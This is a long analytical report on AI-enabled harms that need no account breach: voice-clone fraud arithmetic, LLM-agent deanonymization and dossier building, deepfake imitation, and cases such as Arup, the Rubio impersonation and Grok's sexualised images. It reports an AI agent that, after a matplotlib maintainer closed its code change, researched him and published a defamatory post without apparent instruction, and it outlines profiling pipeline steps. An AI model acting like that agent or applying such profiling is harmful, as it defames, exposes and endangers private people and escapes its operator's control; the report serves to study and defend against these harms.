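For a simple fraud, expected harm is the number of targets multiplied by the chance of success and the average loss per success. Without AI, a stranger telephones 20 families and pretends to be a friend of each family's daughter. At a 2% success rate and €2,000 a time, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × €2,000, or €800. With AI, the stranger reaches 80 families at a 5% success rate, and the expected loss is 80 × 0.05 × €2,000, or €8,000. The uplift from AI is €7,200.

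The total expected loss rises tenfold because the stranger reaches four times as many families and is two and a half times as likely to succeed with each. Looking at a single family would hide most of this increase, because the expected loss for any one father rises only from €40 to €100. A company that tested only whether its cloned voices fooled people would miss the larger factor, the number of families the stranger can reach.

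The result also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues gave human experts the same profiling task as their AI agent, which is the sort of comparison an analyst needs. But "existing tools" may already include other AI products. If ten companies sell equally good voice cloning, closing the stranger's account at one of them barely inconveniences him, so each company can truthfully report almost no uplift. Uplift is therefore worth calculating twice, once against everything else on the market and once against the tools people had before any product of this kind existed. A company can use the first figure to see what its own restrictions would achieve, and a government can use the second to see how much harm the whole technology adds.

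Money is also only part of the harm. Slupska and Tanczer observe that technology companies usually rank threats by financial loss and struggle to account for psychological damage or a ruined reputation. Converting Ana's distress into euros would give a single total, but it would require a made-up exchange rate. Listing the distress separately is more honest, though it makes threats harder to compare.

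### Partners, companies and states

Changing the actor changes most of the table. An abusive partner has one target and may spend years on her, so the resources needed per target hardly limit him. He already knows her habits, friends and fears, so AI may add little to what he can find out. He can also recognise a weakness that outsiders cannot. A lawyer told Freed and colleagues about abusers who post coded threats that look innocuous to everyone except the victim. According to Slupska and Tanczer, an abuser may become violent if his partner removes his account from the smart lock, so the threat model has to include what the actor does after someone stops him.

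A company may cause harm without intending to. Chen and colleagues list headhunting firms that screen candidates automatically and platforms that add outside data to their users' profiles. These practices can affect an enormous number of people, while each person's loss may be small or invisible. A candidate rejected because software matched her to the wrong person will probably never learn why. Companies are easier to regulate than anonymous individuals because they have an address and a legal department.

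Money rarely limits how many people a state can target. A government could combine public photographs, posts and membership lists to identify the people at a demonstration, and the harm would extend to anyone deterred from attending the next one. State threats also include persuasion campaigns. Soltani's argument for abusability testing drew partly on Russian disinformation on social media, according to the Wired article reproduced by MacSurfer. In such cases the subject row should name a community as well as individuals, a recommendation from sociotechnical security.

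### An agent that acted without instruction

All of these actors choose what to do, but in February 2026 Scott Shambaugh became the target of an attack that probably nobody had chosen. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, and he closed the request because the project required a human who understood the code to be involved. The maintainers had also set the task aside for new programmers to learn on.

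Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published a post about him on its own blog. The post, about 1,100 words long, named him, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology.

No access control failed. The agent had its own accounts, and the facts it collected were public. Shambaugh's reputation still suffered somewhat. By his own rough estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post without his reply. He was better prepared than most people would be, because he had already removed his details from data brokers, recognised the writer as an AI agent, and had time to publish a rebuttal the same day.

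It is unclear whether a person ordered the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate AI agents from their own computers. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. A file that set the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with a crude warning to behave decently. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that instruction was added.

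Activity records support the operator's account. Shambaugh found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it messages throughout, and nobody outside has seen the message logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is filed under an incident whose title still has the word "allegedly".

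The exact degree of autonomy matters considerably for a threat model, although Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the public because cheap and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. If the operator gave the order, the actor row lists a malicious person, and the threat of punishment might deter the next one. If not, the row lists a careless person and a system whose behaviour that person did not foresee. A rule against harassment would not have deterred someone who did not plan to harass anybody, but a requirement to approve each post before publication could have stopped this one.

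The uplift calculation changes in the same way. An operator who only wanted to see whether an agent could fix scientific software would have done Shambaugh no harm with older tools, so the baseline is zero and all of the harm counts as uplift.

### Where the model is weak

Even with an entry in every row, the table describes only one way of hurting one family. Slupska and Tanczer concede that an unlimited number of things can go wrong with a product and that listing them can be overwhelming. They narrow the search with five patterns of abuse drawn from earlier studies, including harmful messages and exposure of private information. Even a short exercise can help. The Nexus of Privacy's *Social threat modeling* cites an analysis in which Casey Fiesler took a few minutes to identify major opportunities for abuse in a Twitter feature for audio posts. Catalogues of past harms are still poor guides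 to new ones. In 2025, for example, few maintainers would have listed "an agent publishes an attack on me because I declined its code".

Likelihoods are even harder to estimate. Slupska and Tanczer built their model on interviews and testimony because detailed statistics on technology-related abuse did not exist, and they call for better data. Freed and colleagues counted how many participants raised a subject, which doesn't measure how often it happens. Any success rate in a table like Ana's will therefore be partly a guess.

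A guessed success rate can still be useful if the analyst varies it. With 80 calls and €2,000 lost per successful call, the AI-assisted fraud matches the old €800 loss at a success rate of only 0.5%. Cloned voices could therefore be a quarter as effective as the stranger's old story without lowering the expected harm. The €7,200 figure depends heavily on the guess, but the conclusion that quicker attempts increase harm holds even if the guessed rate is much too high. It would fail if the AI tools saved the fraudster no time, so the time spent per target is the first number to measure.

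Analysts' backgrounds may distort a threat model more than any number in it. Slupska and Tanczer describe an earlier review by Slupska of 40 papers on smart-home security. Only one explicitly addressed partner violence, and it dismissed the risk. The researchers were presumably competent, but they pictured a burglar or a distant hacker rather than a partner who had installed the lock himself. Slupska and Tanczer recommend diverse teams and active collaboration with groups such as domestic abuse services.

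Consultation can also miss affected people. All 39 survivors in the study by Freed and colleagues were women, and nearly all had left the abuser, so people still living with one were barely represented. A cloning company that interviewed only its customers would have a worse problem, because it would interview neither Ana nor her father.

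## How can combining public facts harm someone?

The stranger who robbed Ana's father already knew whose family he was targeting. Other people start with an anonymous account and want to learn who owns it. Combining public facts helps both, because a few ordinary facts are enough to identify one person.

### How many facts single someone out

Information theory measures identifying facts in bits, and each bit halves the number of people the facts could describe. Halving the world's eight billion people 33 times leaves fewer than one, so about 33 bits can identify anyone alive.

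Rare facts contribute more bits than common ones:

**Bits from a fact = log₂(1 ÷ the share of people it is true of)**

A fact true of half of all people gives one bit of identifying information, and a fact true of one person in a thousand gives about ten.

Suppose Ana also writes on a health forum under an invented name. Over several years she mentions her town, her job, her sex and the year she was born. The shares below are made up, but plausible:

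| Fact | Share of people | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a town of 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 17.6 | 40,000 |
| Works as a physiotherapist | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 80 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Was born in a particular year | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The 33.9-bit total overstates how far these facts narrow the search, because bits add up only when facts are independent, and these are not. If three quarters of physiotherapists are women, learning Ana's sex rules out only 20 of the 80. Physiotherapists are also of working age, so learning her birth year divides the remaining 60 by about 40, not 80. That leaves one or two women, so the facts may not be enough to single out Ana.

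Ana is still at risk, because almost any further detail will show which of the two candidates she is. If she writes that her father has just turned seventy, that is true of perhaps one woman in 200 of her age, so it probably isn't true of the other candidate.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, trace this kind of identification back to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who showed that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Eighty years contain about 29,200 birth dates, which makes about 58,400 combinations of date and gender. If 10,000 people in one postal area were spread evenly over those combinations, about 84% of them would have a combination that nobody else in the area had.

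The other famous example is Netflix's release of customers' film ratings, without names, for a research contest. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked some of those ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of preferences per person. Their method gave obscure films more weight than popular ones because rare facts carry more bits of identifying information. They accepted a match only if its score was high enough, which limited the number of false matches.

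Both results relied on data that already had dates and ratings in columns. Most of what people write online is free text, and until recently a person had to read it to extract the facts.

### When effort was the protection

The US Supreme Court put the phrase "practical obscurity" into law in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a private citizen. Much of the information in such a record is already public in courthouses. The Court still ruled that the FBI could withhold it, because papers that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country are very different from a computerised summary in one place.

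The mosaic theory began as a government argument for secrecy, in which officials told judges that an adversary could piece together a secret from documents that looked harmless. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Anybody could have watched one of his trips, but no passer-by would have seen them all. The court therefore treated the tracking as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state.

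When that case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority decided it on the narrower ground that officers had physically attached the device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing separately, said that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks was difficult and expensive. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements.

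None of these rulings would stop the man who telephoned Ana's father. *Reporters Committee* concerns what a government agency has to release, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private individuals. European law goes further. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public. Delisting makes a page harder to find through a search engine but doesn't remove it.

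Most people, then, were protected by the time and money an investigation took. A stranger could have spent a week on Ana's past at any time in the last twenty years, but almost nobody had a reason to. Lermen and colleagues stress that AI models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is that an investigation now takes less time and money.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

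Nobody can check a guess about a truly anonymous account without exposing its owner, so this kind of identification is hard to study ethically. Lermen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

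For larger numbers, the researchers built a separate process with four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each person's posts into a short profile of jobs, places, interests and chance remarks.
2. **Search.** Another model converts each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. A computer can then find the closest candidates among many thousands in moments.
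3. **Reason.** A language model reads the closest candidates and picks the best one or none. In the LinkedIn test, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

Recall and precision measure how well the matching works. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker correctly identifies. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the attacker makes fewer guesses and is surer of each.

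In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of them. Searching by embeddings alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%. That step, reading a shortlist and weighing the candidates, used to require a patient person.

A larger pool of candidate accounts gives people only limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with all 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

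How much a person has written matters more. In another test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into posts from the main film forum and posts from smaller film forums, then tried to match each user's two sets using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

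### What a 90% precision rate means for the other 10%

Lermen and colleagues report up to 68% recall at 90% precision. Suppose an attacker achieves this on 10,000 anonymous accounts, each with a true match among the candidates. The attacker correctly identifies 6,800 people. Those are 90% of the attacker's guesses, so about 756 of the roughly 7,556 guesses are wrong. The attacker makes no guess about the other 2,444 accounts.

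In reality many accounts have no match to find. Their owners may not use LinkedIn, or may never have put their real name on anything public. Any name the attacker attaches to such an account is bound to be wrong, so precision falls:

**Precision = correct names ÷ (correct names + wrong names where a match existed + names given where none existed)**

The attacker's method and threshold stay the same throughout the table, and only the number of accounts with a match changes. The illustrative assumption is that the attacker wrongly names one in ten accounts without a match.

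| Accounts with a match | Correct names | Wrong, match existed | Wrong, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 6,800 | 756 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 680 | 76 | 900 | 41% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 68 | 8 | 990 | 6% |

In the bottom row, an attacker whose method seemed 90% reliable would be wrong roughly fifteen times for every time they were right.

A careful attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find at least 9% of the findable people at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This is their least well-supported result. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, so the attacker would name nine people correctly and could make only one mistake among the other 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of those received a wrong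 name, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as three in 5,000, or about 600 wrong names in the full million. The test suggests that a few people remain findable under very strict settings, but it is too small to show that mistakes would be as rare as one in a million.

### Building the profile

An attacker may be able to learn something damaging about a person without knowing their name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that reads a pseudonymous user's posts and lists what they reveal. One AI agent plans the work, another fetches posts in batches of ten, a third infers personal details and a fourth removes contradictions and duplicates. The inferences are often indirect. For example, one Reddit user revealed something about his height by wondering whether he would fit in a Miata, a small sports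 car.

Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 details per person, including health conditions and relationships, and worked 120 times faster than human profilers at a fiftieth of the cost. Two of the researchers checked a random 1,000 details and agreed with every one that the system had rated at least four out of five for confidence. But they checked the details only against the posts, so if a user had lied about their age on Reddit, the false age would have counted as correct. Partly for this reason, the researchers also used a second group of 220 Twitter users, whose details they could compare with public information.

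AutoProfiler was deliberately built without a step that attaches a name. Chen and colleagues, whose threat model appeared in the previous section, describe how an agent could find the name. In their example, a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting a paper for a security conference, hides the identifying details and adds that it is their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference publishes its accepted papers with the authors' names and universities. The city has only one university, so the agent looks for a first author from there.

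Hiding the name in the screenshot did little to protect the person's identity, because the acceptance alone narrowed the candidates from eight billion people to the authors on one published list.

Chen and colleagues report that over 90% of the facts their own profiling agent found were accurate, and that each profile took under ten minutes and cost under $3. The accuracy figure does not measure how many facts the agent missed.

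### The test against private investigators

On 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues published the most thorough experiment so far. Their agent receives a person's name, with enough detail to rule out namesakes, and writes a dossier on that person. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the agent did this for about 140 people who had agreed beforehand. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

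Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their dossier in full and answered questions about it. On average, they rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10. Eighty per cent found at least one item startling, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. The median volunteer guessed that a human would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier.

People are poor judges of how long an unfamiliar job takes, so the researchers also hired three professional investigators to compare with the AI agent. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian security site, describes the comparison. The investigators and the agent worked on the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators spent about four hours per person and answered 55%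 correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

Seven people is a small sample, and the rules suited the agent. The investigators couldn't interview anyone or visit an address, which is a large part of what clients pay them for. They could still use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, so the comparison was between an AI agent and a modern professional working online.

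The price difference changes who is worth investigating. A fraudster who expects to make $100 from an average family would lose money by paying $284 to research each one, but would profit at $16. Full dossiers on 10,000 people would cost $1 million at $100 each. At 30 hours per person and the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, the same work would cost $21.6 million and occupy a hundred full-time investigators for about a year and a half.

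### What the facts do to people

Some of the harm is that other people find out about someone's private life. The dates in one volunteer's dossier showed that two relationships had overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer "thought was well hidden." Another dossier included the disappearance of the volunteer's father from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about.

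A volunteer can consent to an investigation of their own life, but it can also expose parents, former partners and children who never agreed to take part. According to Antipov, one dossier included information about a family member in a psychiatric institution. Deleting a post may come too late to prevent harm. Chen and colleagues looked at recent incidents in which AI tools kept producing profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had removed the original posts.

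CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said that her legal name had not been public until Grok revealed it, and that other AI tools had since copied her details across the internet. A performer in her position is in physical danger if the wrong person gets her address.

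Stalkers benefit in the same way. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. The volunteer believed the address was not anywhere online. Someone who has moved to escape a violent partner may carefully avoid publishing their address but still own a domain like that, or have a cousin who tags photographs. Lermen and colleagues name abuse survivors, activists and whistleblowers among the people who depend on anonymity.

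A blackmailer needs a secret, a name and a way to contact the victim. Public dates can reveal an affair, and a dossier on a named person usually provides the name and contact details. Blackmailers used to need luck or an inside source to find out who had something to hide. With an agent that investigates each person for a few dollars, a blackmailer could research a thousand people and write only to the twenty who have something to hide. There is no evidence yet that anyone has done this at scale with such an agent, but the experiments show that the research stage is affordable.

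Errors in a dossier can harm its subject in a different way. Almost 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one error. Some were silly, such as when the agent found a Facebook page for a family's cat and identified the cat as a volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the participant thought could end someone's career.

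Antipov reports that a close check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements to be false. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could have done significant harm. At those rates, a dossier of 400 statements would contain about twelve false ones, of which one or two could do significant harm. An employer reading it could not easily tell which statements were false, and the 388 accurate ones would make the false ones more believable.

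The 756 people in the earlier calculation are even worse off, because someone has attached a stranger's entire posting history to each of their names. A man wrongly linked to an extremist account can't prove he didn't write its posts unless he persuades the real author to come forward.

The attacker has little reason to care about identifying the wrong person. A blackmailer who writes to the wrong person wastes one email, and a harasser may never learn of the mistake. Lermen and colleagues concentrate on methods with very few false matches, which makes sense for measuring what is possible. An attacker who loses little from errors would set a much lower threshold for accepting a match and tolerate many more false ones.

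### Do the experiments overstate the danger?

The people in these studies are not typical. Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles have shown they don't mind being found, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for that reason. Paleka and colleagues' volunteers agreed to an investigation, which the most private people would presumably refuse. Some also had technical habits, such as running their own domains and publishing code. Around 50 volunteers did not complete the review, perhaps because they found their dossiers dull or upsetting. These two reasons would bias the averages in opposite directions.

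In a small but more natural test, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had released after partly redacting them to protect the participants. They ran their agent on the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they could not confirm them. Those nine are 27% of the scientists they tried and 7% of all 125, well below the 67% on Hacker News. But the agent worked from a single interview with each scientist, and the scientists had been promised some privacy.

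The studies also understate the risk in some ways. Lermen and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.2, which stronger models have since surpassed, and the agent that beat the investigators later in the year did better with a larger budget. Recall on cautious users is probably lower than the headline numbers today, but it is likely to rise.

Another objection is that some of the agent's methods went beyond reading web pages. Paleka and colleagues mention inferring time zones from Git commits, the saved changes in a common tool for managing code. But each commit carries a time stamp that anyone can read on a public project, and using it is clearly permitted.

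The agent also guessed subdomains by brute force, trying many likely words to find out which ones existed. A subdomain is the part before the main name in a web address, such as "photos" or "test". If the page opens without a password, no access control has blocked the request, so the access was permitted under this report's definition. The owner may have believed that an unpublished address was private, but that belief relied on practical obscurity, which AI removes.

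If the address contains a long random string that the owner shares only with chosen people, the string works as a password, and guessing it amounts to getting past access control. US courts have come close to this question but have not settled it. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer after an associate's program guessed serial numbers in AT&T web addresses and collected the email addresses of more than 100,000 iPad owners. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

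Leaked data is a clearer exception because it fails the reach test. Antipov reports that the agent's sources included commercial services for searching past leaks, so some of its findings may fall outside the category of harm without a breach. Its scores are best read as an upper limit on what it could achieve with permitted sources alone. The address hidden in the email domain and the overlapping relationships still show that inference from open material can do a lot of damage by itself.

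Data brokers were selling profiles long before AI systems could compile them, and some of the brokers' data can't be found through a web search. The Committee to Protect Journalists describes how the German reporter Ingo Dachwitz found his own data in a free sample from a location database, after he had allowed a weather app to track him. A stalker with a record of someone's movements would have little need to compile other facts about them.

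But the investigators in the contest could use brokers' paid databases, and they still answered only 55% of the questions. A broker's file has fixed entries, such as past addresses and likely income, which aren't enough to answer a question like "has this person ever hidden a relationship?" Someone has to form a theory and look for evidence, and that work has become cheap.

The two industries are also merging. The agent itself queried commercial databases, and Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial-recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that starts from a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers and social media accounts. Even the ads someone sees can reveal personal traits. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes a study in which researchers gave language models the Facebook ads that 891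 people had seen. The models inferred these traits about as well as humans could, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. The existence of brokers is a good reason to doubt that anyone's privacy was intact before AI agents arrived, but agents could still make a significant difference because they can combine everything the brokers sell with other sources.

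## How can imitation harm someone when no account is stolen?

A fraudster can learn from a profile whom to contact and what to mention. The man who called Ana's father also had to sound like Ana, and a clip from her conference talk was enough to copy her voice. Copying a voice or face once took an impressionist or a film studio, but current systems need only a few seconds of recording or one photograph.

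### Three acts with one name

People use "impersonation" for three acts. One is logging in as someone else. A thief who types Ana's password poses as her to her bank's computer, and Ana loses money or privacy. This is a breach because the thief has got past access control.

An imitator can also convince a third party that they are someone else without using any account. The person who believes the lie usually suffers most, as Ana's father did. The person imitated may suffer too, because others now connect their name with a theft or an insult.

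Imitation can also mean making a false image or recording of someone. This can harm the person even when nobody is deceived, as when a woman's colleagues share a nude picture of her that they all know is fake.

Deceiving a third party and fabricating an image can both be harms without a breach.

### From a short sample to a voice or a face

A voice-cloning program takes the words to speak and a sample of the voice to speak them in. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one that needs only three seconds of speech. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of recordings in ten languages. The model learned general pronunciation from those recordings, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to one speaker.

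An encoder turns the sample into an embedding that represents the voice. A language model then predicts small units of sound from the text, much as a chatbot predicts words, and the embedding steers those predictions towards that voice. A decoder converts the units into audio. If the user also supplies a transcript of the sample, the system copies the speaker's rhythm and intonation better.

The smaller version produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds when it serves one user. That is fast enough for a phone conversation, although the caller still has to give it text.

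Anyone can download the Qwen team's models, which removes one of the points of intervention in Ana's threat model. A cloning company can inspect an upload, but no company sees what happens on a fraudster's own computer. There are also many such systems. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a new system with 19 earlier systems and variants. The new system was trained on a fiftieth as much speech as Qwen's but scored higher on an English test of how closely a copy matches the original speaker.

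Imitating a face takes similarly little source material. Face-swap software replaces the face of a person on camera with somebody else's. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a method that works from one decent photograph. Processing ten minutes of high-definition video took 11 to 12 minutes, which is slightly too slow for live use, but a lower resolution would make it fast enough.

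Other systems animate a still picture. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), some alter only the mouth to fit a soundtrack, while others generate the whole face's movement from the audio. One dubs video at 30 frames per second, though only at a small frame size. *FiCA* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Meta, builds a photorealistic 3D head from one portrait in about five seconds and can then animate it live.

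A single model can also generate both voice and picture. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that one extra layer and some further training let a video generator produce speech in a voice copied from a short recording. Ana's conference video contains far more material than these methods require.

### Can people tell?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For real clips of two people with similar voices, the figure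 was 11%.

Another 300 listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial and tried to pick them out. The table shows their errors alongside those from two newer studies of video. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested young adults on short clips of public figures with sound. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested students on five-second silent clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators.

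| Study | People | Material | Fakes judged real | Real clips judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voices | 39% | 33% |
| Chen and Goh | 195 | Video with sound | 28% | 21% |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Silent video | 47% | 24% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. If Ana's father judged voices no better than these listeners and hung up whenever one sounded artificial, he would hang up on a third of genuine calls. He might do better because he has known his daughter's voice all her life, while the listeners were judging strangers' voices. But he was also worried, on a telephone, and not listening for a fake. Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, so keeping a suspicious caller talking may help a little.

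People have rated some AI-generated faces as more human than photographs of real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in cloned voices and did not find it (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*).

Results for silent video varied widely around the average. Most of the clips were generated from written descriptions, so they showed someone who only resembled the original speaker. An impersonator would more likely start from a real picture. When LTX 2.3, a freely available model, animated the first frame of a genuine video, viewers identified only 25% of the results as fake. They also wrongly rejected 24% of genuine clips, so they effectively couldn't tell the two apart. That result is based on 107 judgments of very short clips, with no voice to compare with the lips. Each clip took about three minutes to make on a powerful processor, so the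 method is better suited to posted videos than to live calls.

Chen and Goh's participants did better, possibly because the videos had sound and they knew something about the speakers. The deepfakes they watched also came from public sites such as YouTube and used familiar techniques like face swapping. Participants felt equally confident about real and fake videos, and those who combined what they saw, heard and knew were no more accurate on the fakes. In the much smaller *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people had to decide whether a speaker was the person named, which is closer to a fraud victim's problem. They misjudged 27% of the fakes.

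Software does not reliably do better. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of face manipulations, using a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The detector that scored best on another collection of face fakes, at 94, scored 50 on the new videos. A different detector, retrained on clips from one recent generator, scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators and 70 on the fourth. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, and detectors will need retraining as new generators appear.

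### Imitation in writing

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get a click, a password or a payment. Carrier Management (2025) describes a 2024 study led by security researcher Fred Heiding, in which emails written by ChatGPT persuaded university students to click about as often as emails written by people.

In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested nine chatbot-written emails on 108 older American volunteers. About 11%, or roughly 12 people, clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Digital Watch's *Generative AI enables rapid phishing attacks on older users* reports that the emails posed as charities and that some chatbots at first refused to help.

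International Finance notes that the test was not designed to rank the chatbots, so using these numbers to do so would be a mistake. The test also included no emails written by people, so it cannot show any uplift from using a chatbot. An appeal that claims to come from a charity is also a weaker form of imitation than a message that claims to come from a daughter or a boss.

Phishing is a borderline case because a click can lead either to a stolen login, which is a breach, or to a payment the victim makes, which is not. Experiments must stop at the click for ethical reasons, so they measure the combined risk of both outcomes.

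### Arup, January 2024

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

He then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other staff. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), he was the only real person on the call, and the fraudsters had worked from video and audio they found on YouTube. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports, for a total of HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

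Arup's controls on who could log in to its systems and who could pay out its money both worked. The employee who instructed the banks had permission to make transfers, and Arup told the Financial Times that "none of our internal systems were compromised", according to Tech Monitor. But nothing verified that the people in the meeting were who they appeared to be. Calling the finance chief back on a known number might have exposed the fraud.

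### Marco Rubio, June 2025

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a display name that looked like the State Department email address of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. They contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails in an AI-generated voice for at least two of them, according to a department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

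The State Department protects its officials' accounts, and Signal protects its users' accounts from one another. The impostor did not have to get past either protection, because he or she used a new account. The address in the display name was a nickname, which Signal lets users choose for themselves. ASIS International notes that it did not work as an email address.

According to the cable described in Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025), the department faced no direct cyber threat, but information could leak if the people contacted were compromised. Investigators suspected that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts, and a stolen login would have made the incident a breach.

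Despite that headline, Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, found no public evidence that any recipient had fallen for the messages. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily an impostor can reach powerful people than of how much damage follows. The attempt was not isolated, since the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists public warnings from May and December 2025 about people posing as senior US officials.

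### Grok, January 2026

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with xAI's chatbot, Grok. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the feature accepted plain requests such as "put her in a bikini". Some users posted requests in replies to women's selfies.

According to Newswav, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced over three million sexualised images in 11 days, almost 25,000 of them containing children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively counted at least 1.8 million images of women, or 41% of the posts it analysed. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the more than 20,000 images it examined.

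These totals count images and don't measure how many people were harmed, since one woman may appear in dozens and some of the people shown may be invented. A smaller sample is more informative. The Guardian reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

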